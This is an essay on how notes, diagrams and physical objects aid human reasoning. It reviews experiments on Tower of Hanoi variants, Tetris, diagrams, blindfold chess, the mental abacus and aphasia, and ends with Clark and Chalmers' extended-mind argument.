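In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, Jiajie Zhang (1993) had 80 psychology students play the number game or one of three equivalents against a computer, with 20 students for each version. One equivalent used circles joined by lines, as in noughts and crosses. In the other two, each of nine large circles contained either small shapes or small coloured dots, and a player won by taking three large circles that shared a shape or a colour.

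The computer always went first and could not lose, so the students tried to draw. In effect, the computer kept setting the trap that Ben set for Ana. To draw, the students had to take 5 (the centre) on their first move and any odd number (a side) on their second. After that they only had to block. They stopped after ten draws in a row or 50 games.

The line version was by far the easiest, followed by the colour version, and the shape and number versions were hardest. The students' first moves explain much of the difference. Someone choosing at random would take the 5 in 1.25 of the first ten games on average, since eight numbers are left after the computer's move. Students with lines took the centre far more often than that, perhaps because more lines run through it than through any other circle. Students with numbers took the 5 about as often as chance would predict and preferred numbers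 above 5, which may seem a faster way to reach 15. Students with shapes or colours were drawn to the circles with the most objects in them, which led some to the right first move but then made a wrong second move more likely.

Zhang then changed the computer's strategy so that it started with 5 and students had to choose even numbers (corners) on their first two moves. All 60 students in this experiment succeeded. The shape and colour versions were now about as easy as the line version, because choosing the fullest circle was now the right move. Students still needed more games with the number version. A layout that had misled people in one task helped them in another, although it displayed the same information both times.

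The gap between numbers and lines does not favour either view, because students with numbers had to add in their heads, which takes up working memory. The gap between colours and lines is more informative, because both versions showed the winning sets and required no adding, yet students with colours did worse in the first experiment. Familiarity with noughts and crosses could explain that. Zhang argues that it doesn't, because the line version had no advantage over shapes and colours in the second experiment. But that task was so easy that an advantage from familiarity would have been hard to detect.

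### Rules in the head and rules in the objects

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves discs of different sizes between three poles. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, turned it into a story about a waitress who has to move three items to the right customers. She may move only one at a time. She may put an item only where it will be the largest, and from any place she may take only the largest. (In the usual puzzle, the sizes are the other way round.)

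| Version | Rules to remember | Rules built into the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | All three | None |
| Rings on poles | One at a time; only where it will be the largest | Only the largest can leave, because it is on top |
| Full cups of coffee, stacked | One at a time | Only the top cup can leave; a small cup set on a larger one would spill the coffee |

The three versions have the same 27 possible arrangements and allow the same moves between them. Eighteen students solved all three in varying order, after they had twice recited the rules they had to remember without a mistake. They took longer and made more moves and errors with the oranges than with the cups. Results for the rings were close to those for the cups, and the difference was not significant. Nobody broke a built-in rule, and few students could state the built-in rules afterwards.

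Zhang and Norman offer two explanations, each supporting a different view. Players who have to remember a rule must also check it mentally, which leaves less working memory for planning. But the cups may also have suggested a strategy. The puzzle becomes easy once a player gets the smallest item to its destination first, and a stack of cups makes it fairly obvious that the smallest belongs at the bottom. Students got the smallest item there first in 16 of 18 games with the cups, compared with 11 of 18 with the oranges and 10 of 18 with the rings. Building a rule into an object both relieves memory and changes what the player sees, so we cannot tell from this comparison which matters more.

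Two other experiments in the same paper varied the number of rules, with 24 students in each. When students had to remember every rule, the puzzle was harder with three rules than with four. When the extra rules were built into the objects, each added rule made the puzzle harder or left it about the same. Zhang and Norman offer quite a good explanation based on memory. They suggest that students whose memory was full of rules could not plan and made whatever moves the rules allowed, so a fourth rule helped by narrowing their choices, while students with memory to spare could plan, and more rules got in the way.

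Their last experiment is harder for the memory view to explain. Thirty-six students solved versions of the puzzle in which they had to remember all three rules but could always see the whole arrangement. The versions differed only in how the objects showed the arrangement. In one, students moved balls of three sizes between three places. In another, they turned three stacked cylinders, each with a red, a green and a yellow side. Students were faster and made fewer errors when location carried part of the information than when they had to rely on size and colour alone.

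Some versions also required students to remember an arbitrary ranking of colours, with red above green and green above yellow. This made no significant difference compared with ranking by size. Layout did matter, even when the rules to remember were the same. Zhang and Norman suggest that people link an object's size to its colour through its location, and can skip that step if location is already one of the two properties.

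*Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) defends the memory view in more detail. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon had found that some versions of the Tower of Hanoi took people up to 16 times as long as others, and the 1991 paper presents a computer model that explains such differences by the load on working memory. In two of the versions, three monsters hold globes. The monsters pass globes to each other in one version and change the sizes of their globes in the other. To check whether a move is legal, the player has to compare globes. This is easiest when one monster holds both globes, and harder when different monsters hold them, because the player has to carry the size of one globe across to the other. If globes change size, the player first has to imagine the new size.

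The model calculates memory load by adding up the objects and places a player has to imagine, the subgoals and the current rule. Its memory holds about five chunks, and if the load exceeds that, any item may drop out. At first, a single rule takes up three to five chunks, which leaves almost no room to plan even two moves ahead. Each time the model breaks a rule, it may learn that rule better, and the rule then takes up only one chunk. This matches the behavior of people, who spend most of their time making moves that bring them no closer to the goal and then finish quickly, at about the same speed in easy and hard versions.

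The model shows that memory limits can produce very large layout effects. However, it does so by assuming that the way a problem is presented determines how much a person has to imagine, which abandons the idea that paper is just a store. Its success is also less impressive than it would be on unfamiliar problems, because Kotovsky and Kushmerick based the loads on experiments with the same family of puzzles.

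### Moving things in order to see them

If people needed only stored information, pencil and paper should work as well as objects they can move. *Thinking With a Mouse* (Lewis and Spoor, 1993) compared the two on a puzzle in which monsters change the sizes of their globes. Twenty students solved it by clicking on pictures on a computer screen, and six used pencil and paper. The paper group took 42 minutes on average. The screen users were split into two groups, and the one with the stricter test, in which a mistake sent students back to the start, took 23 minutes.

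A sketch records the position of the puzzle as well as a screen does. Lewis and Spoor conclude that the hard part is imagining the result of a move, not remembering the position, because real objects don't change size when someone wants them to. The screen showed students the change, so they didn't have to imagine it. Results from the ordinary Tower of Hanoi support this. People can easily imagine moving a disc from one pole to another, and the screen gave no advantage. Students using it took longer and averaged more than 40 moves, while those with paper averaged 10.5, close to the minimum of seven. Moves were easy to make on screen, which seems to have encouraged students to try things instead of planning. Noyes and Garland (2003), in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi*, found that people who solved the puzzle in their heads were the most efficient, although they took longer.

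The comparison is weak in some respects, since one group had only six people, and only they were told to think aloud, which may have slowed them down. Lewis and Spoor mention an earlier experiment in which people inflated and deflated real balloons with valves. They took about 19 minutes, and the balloons did little to help beginners. A movable model seems to help only if people can move it quickly.

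The computer game Tetris is a purer case, because the player has nothing to remember. Shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns and shifts each one to fit the gaps below. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported in 1994 that players often rotate a piece more than they need to place it. They called this an epistemic action, which a person takes to find something out instead of to get closer to the goal. According to figures that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers quoted from this work, turning a piece by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including 0.2 seconds to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about a second.

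A Tetris player who turns a piece on the screen stores no information by doing so, because the piece stays in full view and its other orientations can all be worked out from the one shown. Pressing the button saves the player from imagining the rotation, so the player only has to recognise whether the piece fits. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for any physical action or object that reduces the mental work a task requires. The term covers writing down a carried digit as well as turning a Tetris piece, although writing down the digit reduces what a person has to remember.

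Kirsh (2010), in *Thinking with external representations*, is more cautious about the size of the gain, calling physical rotation only "a bit faster". On this account, the occasional extra turn is still worthwhile because players decide faster and make fewer mistakes when they can see the piece in position.

### Why storage may not be the main benefit

Kirsh complains that people reduce the value of external representations to a "boring claim about external memory". Things in the world behave differently from things in the mind, and most of Kirsh's reasons for using external representations are about what a person can do to them.

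One of these is rearranging. To check whether jigsaw pieces make up a given picture, a person can try to imagine them fitted together or can push them together and look. Imagining gets harder with each piece, and trying to add a twenty-first may make the person lose the whole arrangement, whereas pieces on a table stay in place however many there are. Similarly, a mathematician can copy a result from the bottom of a page and put it next to an assumption from the top, and then see a connection between them.

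A person can also rewrite a problem until the answer is obvious. To solve *x*² + 6*x* = 7, they may notice that (*x* + 3)² equals *x*² + 6*x* + 9. Adding 9 to both sides gives (*x* + 3)² = 16, so *x* + 3 is 4 or −4 and *x* is 1 or −7. The first equation already implied these solutions. Writing stored the intermediate lines, but each line was useful because it was in a form the person could act on.

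Kirsh's clearest example uses two sheets of scattered dots, identical except that the pattern on one has been turned by four degrees. Side by side, the sheets look unrelated, but when one lies on top of the other, the rotation is immediately obvious. Although the sheets already stored all the information, discovering the rotation depended on laying one over the other, which hardly anyone could do accurately in the imagination.

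Kirsh also cites experiments by Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg on ambiguous pictures. People who had seen only one interpretation of a picture before forming a mental image of it rarely found a second in the image. When they look at a drawing, their eyes keep moving over it and they tend to find the alternative. The mental image seems to come with the person's own interpretation, but people can still find something unexpected in a drawing they made themselves.

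These examples are good evidence that storage is not the only benefit, but weaker evidence that storage is a minor one, because Kirsh chose them to make the point and does not measure how often such operations matter in ordinary work. In long multiplication, for instance, people mostly leave the digits where they first wrote them.

Kirsh concedes that using a record takes time and effort. People have to find the right item, perceive it and make sense of it, and nobody has shown that this always takes less effort than remembering it. It probably doesn't when the item is buried in visual clutter. People also spend time matching what is on the page to what they have in mind, for example by turning a map to face the way they are walking or keeping a finger on their place in a recipe. Rearranging objects can also destroy information. Someone who moves a jigsaw piece loses the earlier arrangement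 unless they made a note of it.

### Diagrams that fail or mislead

*How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning* (Bauer and Johnson-Laird, 1993) tested whether diagrams help just by being diagrams, in which case almost any would do. It used problems that contain two "or" statements. One problem states that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. The task is to work out what must follow.

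Each of the three people either is or isn't in the city named, which gives eight combinations, and the two statements rule out three of them. If Julia is in Atlanta, the other two can be anywhere, which gives four of the remaining combinations. If she isn't, Raphael and Paul must be in the cities named, which is the fifth. So either Julia is in Atlanta, or Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. People find this conclusion hard to reach, and five possibilities are slightly more than most people can keep in mind.

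In a preliminary study, Bauer and Johnson-Laird found that diagrams with icons showing whether "or" included "both" had no effect. In the main experiment, the diagrams made the alternative possibilities more explicit. People drew nearly 30% more valid conclusions from them than from the sentences and answered about 35 seconds faster. Both kinds of diagram expressed the same premises, so being on paper doesn't explain why the second kind helped. However, reduced memory load can also explain the improvement, since people who can see the possibilities don't have to hold them in mind.

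Spacing in algebra is harder to explain that way. David Landy and Robert Goldstone, in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (2007), asked people to judge whether algebraic equations were valid, which required them to remember that multiplication comes before addition. The experimenters varied features that have no mathematical meaning, including the spacing between symbols. Someone who sees

```
2+3 × 4
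```

may be tempted to add first and get 20, although the right answer is 14. In all four experiments, people were most accurate when the visual grouping agreed with the mathematical one, and the benefit was greater when the answer depended on the order of operations. The equations stayed in view, and a wider gap adds nothing to remember. The simplest explanation is that people see "2+3" as a unit before they apply any rule. This fits the idea that they do algebra partly by recognising patterns, and it also shows how that habit can lead them to a wrong answer.

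A drawing can mislead by being too specific. Kirsh discusses the theorem that, in a right-angled triangle, the line from the right angle to the middle of the longest side is half as long as that side. The theorem's wording covers every right-angled triangle, but anyone who draws it has to choose a particular one. If the two shorter sides are equal, the line meets the longest side at a right angle. It would be natural to take this for part of the theorem, but it is false for every other right-angled triangle.

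Even a correct diagram is useless to someone who doesn't know how to read it. Larkin and Simon mention physics teachers who complain that students won't draw diagrams, and suggest that these students have not learned the rules for making inferences from diagrams. Beginners also draw diagrams badly. To work out how one railway car moves, a physicist draws only the forces acting on that car. Beginners often include a force that acts on the next car, which spoils the advantage of having everything relevant in one place.

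These failures count against a pure storage view, because a cluttered or badly spaced record contains the same information as a good one. They also rule out the simple opposite view that visible symbols do the reasoning for people. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, quote a complaint that no one had "a clear idea of the cognitive processes" by which pictures help people understand texts, and extend it to graphics in general. Experiments since then have identified several such processes, but no theory predicts how much each will contribute to a new task.

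### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment could use the number game to vary the layout while keeping what people have to remember the same. One group would play with scattered numbers. A second would also have a printed list of the eight winning sets, so that they didn't have to add or remember a sum. A third would have the numbers in the magic square. If paper helps only by storing information, people with the list should do as well as people with the square. If layout also matters, people with the square should do better, because they can see at a glance which lines are open.

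Most adults have played noughts and crosses since childhood, which would give the square an unfair advantage. The experimenters would need an unfamiliar game with the same structure and would have to give each group equal practice with its own layout.

Researchers could then add a memory task like De Neys's, in which people remember a pattern of dots while they play. If a good layout works by saving memory, its advantage should grow when people have dots to remember and be smallest for people with a large working memory. If it works by letting people recognise something they would otherwise have to work out, much of the advantage should remain even when they have little else to remember. Recording eye movements would show how much of the remaining difference comes from search.

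Notes and diagrams probably both store information and change the problem, so an experiment is likely to show how much each effect contributes, and that proportion will vary from task to task. Memory theorists would also need to state, before anyone plays, how many chunks each layout requires, because almost any effect of layout can be redescribed afterwards as a difference in memory load.

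## How far people can reason without external aids

Some people seem to work through long problems without notes or diagrams, which is surprising if these aids both store information and make problems easier to see. Grandmasters play chess without looking at a board, children add on an imagined abacus, and blind mathematicians prove theorems about shapes. They may be reasoning without an aid, which would support the view that slow reasoning is a capacity of the brain. Or they may have memorized the aid, in line with Rumelhart and colleagues' claim that people learn to imagine written marks.

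### Blindfold chess

A blindfold chess player receives the opponent's moves in notation, replies in the same way and never sees the pieces. For years, an annual tournament in Monaco had twelve leading grandmasters play each other twice, once with the position in view and once with only an empty board on a computer screen. Both games were rapid, with less than 30 seconds per move on average.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used six of these tournaments in a 2003 article. According to Chabris's summary in *Selected Publications*, the same 23 grandmasters played hundreds of serious games at a slow pace, at a rapid pace and blindfold, and a chess program looked for their blunders. A blunder was usually a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice, a margin that experts consider enough to win a game. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess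 Reduce the Quality of Game*, repeated the analysis with a stronger program and added six later tournaments. The first row of the table comes from Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, a reply to the 2003 article.

| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Slow | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst, 1993–1998 | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| Jeremic and colleagues, 1993–1998 | – | 7.21 | 9.02 |
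| Jeremic and colleagues, 2002–2007 | – | 5.84 | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference in blunder rates between rapid and blindfold chess games. When a stronger chess program analysed the same games, it detected more blunders in both formats, and the difference between formats became significant per move, though not per game. In the later tournaments, the difference was clear on both measures, with grandmasters blundering about once every 119 moves when playing blindfold and once every 171 moves when they could see the pieces.

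Not seeing the board therefore harms play, but surprisingly little. It raised the blunder rate by 11% to 44%, while playing about six times faster raised it by 36%. The true harm may be greater. Gobet points out that the program catches only gross mistakes, and that players may choose safer moves when they can't see the board. The later blindfold games were also about five moves shorter, which would fit cautious play, although Jeremic and colleagues attribute this to players losing concentration.

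A chess game starts with 32 pieces, about eight times as many items as working memory holds, so masters cannot be remembering the pieces one by one. *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*, by Campitelli and Gobet, reviews experiments by Pertti Saariluoma that help explain what they do instead. Masters who listened to the moves of a game remembered it almost perfectly, even when the moves were random but legal. Their memory was much worse when the moves could break the rules. Random legal moves change a familiar position only slowly, so a master can still find patterns in it, whereas illegal moves soon destroy those patterns.

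Saariluoma also gave players a second task that occupied their visual and spatial memory. The task interfered while they were taking in a position but not afterwards, which suggests that they had by then stored the position in long-term memory. A similar task did make it harder for players to find a good move in a position they had heard. Long-term memory can apparently hold the position, but thinking ahead still uses working memory.

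The players do not seem to rely on a mental photograph, since replacing the pieces with dots hardly affected their memory. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) quotes a typical report from a blindfold champion: "I do not visualize real pieces but I know where they are." It also reports that some of the strongest masters find the sight of a position distracting when they think ahead, perhaps because the board shows the present position while they are thinking about a later one.

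Blindfold chess players can't see the board, but they have spent years learning what happens on it. Choosing a move also requires only the current position, so a player doesn't have to keep a forty-move game in mind as if it were a forty-step argument.

Timur Gareyev set the record for simultaneous blindfold chess in Las Vegas in December 2016, playing 48 games in 19 hours and 9 minutes, according to Guinness World Records' *Most simultaneous blindfolded chess games (total games)*. Gareyev won 35, drew seven and lost six. *Timur Gareyev Plays Record 48 Games Blindfolded* reports that Gareyev had prepared for several years and had played 33 boards in 2013 and 35 earlier in 2016. Inverse's *Blindfold Chess King Reveals His Memory Tricks* describes weeks spent learning a "memory palace", in which each game had its own imaginary room and Elvis or Princess Diana stood for an opening move. A few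 moves into the event, Gareyev decided to stop using it and rely on ordinary chess memory.

### Long-term working memory

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed a general explanation for such feats in a 1995 article, *Long-term working memory*. Most people need time to store something new in long-term memory and cannot count on retrieving it later. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that experts overcome both problems in their own field by recognising new material as something familiar, storing it in a structure that practice has made automatic, and keeping only a cue for retrieving it in working memory.

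An earlier experiment by Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon shows how people build such a structure. A student, S.F., could at first repeat about seven digits, as most people can. S.F., a keen runner, began to hear groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for a mile. S.F. then learned to arrange these groups into larger ones, always in the same order. After more than 230 hours of practice, S.F. could repeat 79 digits but only about six letters.

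S.F.'s drop to six letters means that practice had taught him a storage method that worked only for digits, and had not enlarged his working memory. Something similar can happen with calculation. James Staszewski had two students practise mental multiplication for hundreds of hours, until they could multiply five-digit numbers by two-digit ones at close to an expert's speed. In 2001, Mauro Pesenti and colleagues scanned the brain of the German calculating prodigy Rüdiger Gamm, who had developed his skill by training for hours a day. While multiplying, Gamm used areas associated with long-term memory that untrained people did not use.

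Reading is a skill of this kind that most adults have. Ericsson and Kintsch cite experiments in which people had to stop partway through a text to do an unrelated task. Afterwards, the readers understood the text just as well and needed only about a third of a second longer for the next sentence. Readers evidently do not keep the story so far in working memory.

Long-term working memory is the best evidence in this section for the standard view. S.F. used facts about running to store information in his own long-term memory, without imitating a notebook or any other object. People can therefore overcome the memory limit on slow reasoning without making or imagining marks. But they need a great deal of practice with the same kind of material, which they rarely have when they face a new problem.

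Psychologists disagree about the details. Campitelli and Gobet explain most of the findings on blindfold chess with "templates", large chunks with a fixed core and some open slots. A template might contain the usual pawns of an opening and leave a slot for the position of a bishop. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second. On either theory, experts remember new positions quickly because their long-term memory already contains something very similar.

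### The imagined abacus

On a Japanese-style abacus, each column stands for one digit and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To enter 347, a person moves three one-beads in the first column, four in the next, and the five-bead and two one-beads in the last. Children who train for long enough can put the abacus away and calculate by imagining the beads. Many still move their fingers as if it were there.

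In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner tested children in India who had been trained to calculate with an imagined abacus. The children could keep about three or four columns in mind, which is close to Cowan's limit of four chunks. Each column behaved like a single object with its beads as details. The limit therefore still applies to an imagined abacus, but each chunk holds a digit that the child can change by moving a bead.

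The format also changes what interferes with calculation. Speaking while calculating badly disrupted untrained people, much as repeating "the" disrupted Furst and Hitch's students, but it did little harm to the trained children. Giyoo Hatano and colleagues had found in the 1970s that mental abacus users could answer simple questions on other subjects while they calculated. Having to keep their fingers still or tap them hindered some users, particularly those who had not yet reached the highest level.

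These are strong signs that the children have learned an external aid by heart, since their skill reflects the features of the particular device. The gains are also narrow. Hatano and Keiko Osawa found that the best abacus calculators could repeat far more digits than other people, but no more letters or names of fruit. In a later trial, Barner, Frank and colleagues randomly assigned about 200 Indian schoolchildren to abacus lessons or extra conventional lessons. After three years, the abacus group was better at arithmetic but did no better on general tests of memory or reasoning. The children who benefited most had started with good spatial working memory.

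### The Tower of Hanoi in the head

Grandmasters and abacus champions are unusual people with special training, so the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which no disc may rest on a smaller one, gives a better idea of what ordinary adults can do. The shortest solution for four discs takes 15 moves. Five discs take 31, because the player has to move the top four out of the way (15 moves), move the largest disc (1) and put the four back on top of it (15). Solving the puzzle by splitting it into smaller copies of itself is called goal recursion.

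*The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving* (Fansher, Shah and Hélie, 2022) compared people who imagined the discs with people who moved them on a screen. Everyone had 15 minutes to solve a four-disc puzzle and then 15 minutes to solve a five-disc one. The table gives the results of the larger of two experiments, which had 371 participants.

| | Finished in time | Seconds per move |
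|---|---|---|
| Four discs, imagined | 88% | 12.7 |
| Four discs, on screen | 96% | 5.5 |
| Five discs, imagined | 55% | 14.0 |
| Five discs, on screen | 87% | 5.2 |

Those who finished the five-disc puzzle in their heads needed about 14 fewer moves than those who finished it on screen. This may be partly because only the best solvers managed it mentally. Fansher and colleagues reply that those who ran out of time had not been moving discs at random, since most had made few moves. In their first experiment, with 129 students, those who solved one puzzle in their heads and one on screen reported using sub-goals and remembered sequences more when working mentally, and trial and error more on screen. Lewis and Spoor's students had also tended to use trial and error on screen.

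People may also have learned from practising the puzzle in their heads. In the larger experiment, 79% of those who had imagined the four-disc puzzle later finished the five-disc one, compared with 65% of those who had seen it on screen. But this difference only just reached significance and did not appear in the first experiment. The measures of strategy are also indirect, because a long pause before a move could mean that someone was planning or trying to remember where the discs were.

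Even these participants had external aids. They could see a picture of the starting position and the goal, and when they lost track they could press a key to see the current position for ten seconds. On the five-disc puzzle they did this 13 to 16 times on average, yet 45% still failed to finish it, although it has three simple rules and a 31-move solution.

The experiment cannot show whether the drop from 88% to 55% reflects Cowan's limit. A five-disc position consists of five facts, one for the location of each disc, and a four-disc position of four. But the five-disc puzzle also takes twice as many moves and requires more sub-goals, and people always did it second, so any of these differences could have made it harder.

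### Blind mathematicians and navigators without charts

Leonhard Euler lost almost all his sight in 1766 but published prolifically until his death in 1783. Lev Pontryagin went blind at fourteen and became one of the leading topologists of the twentieth century. Bernard Morin, blind from the age of six, helped show how to turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, allowing the surface to pass through itself.

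The blind mathematicians Euler, Pontryagin and Morin all had substitutes for paper. Euler dictated to his sons and assistants, who also did much of the calculating. Pontryagin's mother read mathematical books and articles aloud to him. Morin made clay models, and told the writer Allyn Jackson that people form their spatial imagination by handling objects, not by looking at them. In the eighteenth century, the Cambridge professor Nicholas Saunderson calculated with pins on a board, and Braille has had a full notation for mathematics since the 1950s.

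These substitutes give a reader less at once than a page does. A finger on a line of Braille touches only a few symbols at a time, so a blind reader cannot take in a whole formula or compare two lines at a glance. Blind mathematicians therefore probably have to keep more in their heads than sighted ones do. Jackson found that most of them work in geometry, which makes sense if long formulas are the hardest thing to handle without a page. Their work shows that people can do mathematics without sight, but not that they can do it without external representations.

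Navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia traditionally sailed between islands more than a hundred miles apart without charts, instruments or writing. The anthropologists Thomas Gladwin and Edwin Hutchins described how they keep track of their position. A navigator knows the points on the horizon where certain stars rise and set, and chooses a reference island off to one side of the route, usually too far away to see. The navigator thinks of the canoe as standing still while the island slides backwards, from under one star to under the next. Each step from star to star is one stage of the journey, so on a voyage of six stages, the canoe is about halfway after three steps.

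The navigator never sees the reference island and estimates its movement from the canoe's speed and the time elapsed, so part of the calculation happens in the head. But the stars are external aids, just as a chart is, and so is the ocean swell, which gives the direction when clouds cover the stars. Navigators learn the star points as children, from teachers who lay out stones in a circle on the ground, and they learn the courses between islands through recitation. In 1976, Mau Piailug, from the island of Satawal, used these skills to guide a canoe about 2,500 miles from Hawaii to Tahiti in about a month.

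Navigation is the best example of long, reliable reasoning without writing, and it weakens any claim that people need texts to calculate over days or weeks. But a navigator repeats the same short step with a new star each time, and generations of earlier sailors worked out the method.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

Speech is the one aid that nearly everyone has with them, and Frankish thinks it is the most powerful. Aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, removes much of it. People with the most severe aphasia can hardly produce or understand sentences, so researchers have to explain tasks to them without words, a neuroscientist told Scientific American.

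In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with extensive damage to the language areas on the left side of the brain. Both scored at or near chance on tests of grammar and had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

In one task, the men saw a short list of digits turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to write down what the same rule would do to a new list. One rule that fits this example is to copy the last digit to the front. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as many as people of similar age without brain damage. In the other task, they chose the missing piece in a grid of geometric patterns and solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, well above the average for their ages. The McGovern Institute at MIT, where part of the team works, reports that the patients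 could also explain the rules they had found with gestures or a sketch.

Arithmetic can also survive severe aphasia. In 2005, Rosemary Varley, who also worked on the new study, and colleagues described three men with the condition who could no longer use grammar to tell who did what in a sentence, but could still do written sums in which the order of the numbers or the position of the brackets mattered.

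Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of 29 healthy adults. They located each person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person read sentences and meaningless strings. They then tested whether these areas were more active during harder reasoning. Finding a rule activated them only slightly more than applying one, and the effect of reading sentences was more than four times as large. Activity in these areas did not differ significantly between harder and easier pattern puzzles.

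Some of the logical arguments in words were easy. For example, if the rule is that a large block is never yellow, and this block is large, then it can't be yellow. Others required people to reason backwards. Under the same rule, a block that turns out to be yellow can't be large. The language areas responded to both kinds about as strongly as to ordinary sentences, since people had to read them, but no more strongly to the harder ones. The harder arguments used a different set of areas, which was also separate from the network people used to find rules and solve pattern puzzles. That network is in the front and upper back of the brain and responds to many difficult tasks.

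Some earlier studies found that people with worse aphasia also reason worse. Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas that reasoning needs, so a stroke can easily damage both. A person who has lost one ability and kept the other is therefore more informative than a correlation, although two people are still a very small sample.

Slow reasoning cannot consist entirely of silent talking in full sentences, or S.A. and G.S. would have failed. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that people reason only in sentences, but a smaller one for Frankish, Carruthers, and Rumelhart and colleagues, who all allow images to do the same job. The men had the digits and patterns on paper in front of them, and they could draw and gesture. Kean and colleagues suggest, like the people they are arguing against, that words, digits and diagrams can help people reason by letting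 them offload intermediate results.

The men had also used language for most of their lives before they lost it, S.A. until age 45 and G.S. until age 48. Inner speech might have taught them habits of reasoning that no longer depend on it. The study did not test how people learn to reason, and other evidence suggests that language matters for that learning. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language could not reliably show the exact number of objects in a group larger than three, although they lived in a society that uses money.

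These replies make the theory harder to test. If a sentence, an image, a gesture or a forgotten habit will do equally well, it is hard to think of a patient who could refute it. Carruthers's version is easier to test because it says that reflection always uses sensory images in working memory. If so, a person who could not form any images should not be able to reason step by step without looking at something.

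Kean and colleagues point out that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas for pronouncing and hearing speech, not those that handle words and grammar. Furst and Hitch's students, who repeated "the" while doing mental arithmetic, therefore probably lost the use of inner speech to store sounds but could still use language itself.

### The length of unaided reasoning

| Task | Who | Practice | How far they got | What they used in place of notes |
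|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers seen for four seconds | Students | Ordinary schooling | 16% of answers wrong | Silent rehearsal |
| Five-disc Tower of Hanoi | Young adults online | Two practice puzzles and a four-disc one | 55% finished; at least 31 moves | A picture of the start and goal, and 13 to 16 looks at the position |
| Mental abacus | Indian schoolchildren | Long training | Three or four columns at once | An imagined abacus |
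| Repeating digits | One student | Over 230 hours | 79 digits | Running times |
| Mental multiplication | Two students | Hundreds of hours | Five digits by two | A practised way of storing interim results |
| One blindfold game | Grandmasters | Many years | About 42 moves, with a blunder every 119 | Familiar positions; an empty board |
| 48 blindfold games | One grandmaster | Many years, and several more of preparation | 19 hours, with 80% of the possible points | Familiar positions |

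The table leaves out patients with aphasia and navigators because both groups had external aids. The patients had lost language but could still use paper, and the navigators could see the sky.

The figures cannot be compared directly, because 79 digits and 42 chess moves measure different things. Still, people without special practice clearly get into difficulty after a few dozen steps at most, even with some help. Those who go much further have spent hundreds or thousands of hours on one kind of material. Only the abacus users clearly carry a mental copy of an external device. The chess players learned with a board but remember something more abstract, and S.F. had no device to copy.

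None of these people worked through a long, unfamiliar kind of problem with nothing to look at. Mathematicians sometimes report finding a proof on a walk, but they have usually spent weeks writing about the problem beforehand, and they write the proof down afterwards to check it. Until somebody directly tests whether people can solve such problems unaided, supporters of the standard view can claim that the brain can extend its own memory, and critics can answer that it has done so only for material people already knew extremely well. For a new problem, a sheet of paper immediately provides the storage that S.F. needed 230 hours to build for digits.

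## Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that an object outside the body can sometimes literally be part of a person's mind. Most people would disagree in a case like that of S.F., the runner who learned to repeat 79 digits from memory. If S.F. had written the digits on a card instead, they would call the card only an aid. Rumelhart and colleagues had called the environment an extension of the mind in 1986, but Clark and Chalmers worked out when this would be true and why.

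### The parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin by comparing turning a Tetris piece mentally, turning it with a button, and turning it with a future brain implant that works as fast as the computer. Most people would count what the implant does as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except that the implant is inside the skull, and whether the skull matters is the point in dispute. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking were it inside the head.

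Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people believe many things they are not thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

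One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that every explanation of what Otto does would then need an extra step about the notebook, while nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing in their heads differs. A skeptic could say that both men believe the same thing, that the address is in the notebook, and then read different addresses.

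Clark and Chalmers do not think that any notebook will do. They list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. They argue that brief interruptions in access do not matter. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, but Inga keeps her beliefs even though she cannot consult them while asleep.

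Few of the aids in the experiments described so far would meet these conditions. A person who multiplies 347 by 286 on paper usually throws the sheet away afterwards. Like the button in Tetris, the sheet could at most be part of the person's thinking during the calculation, not part of what the person believes.

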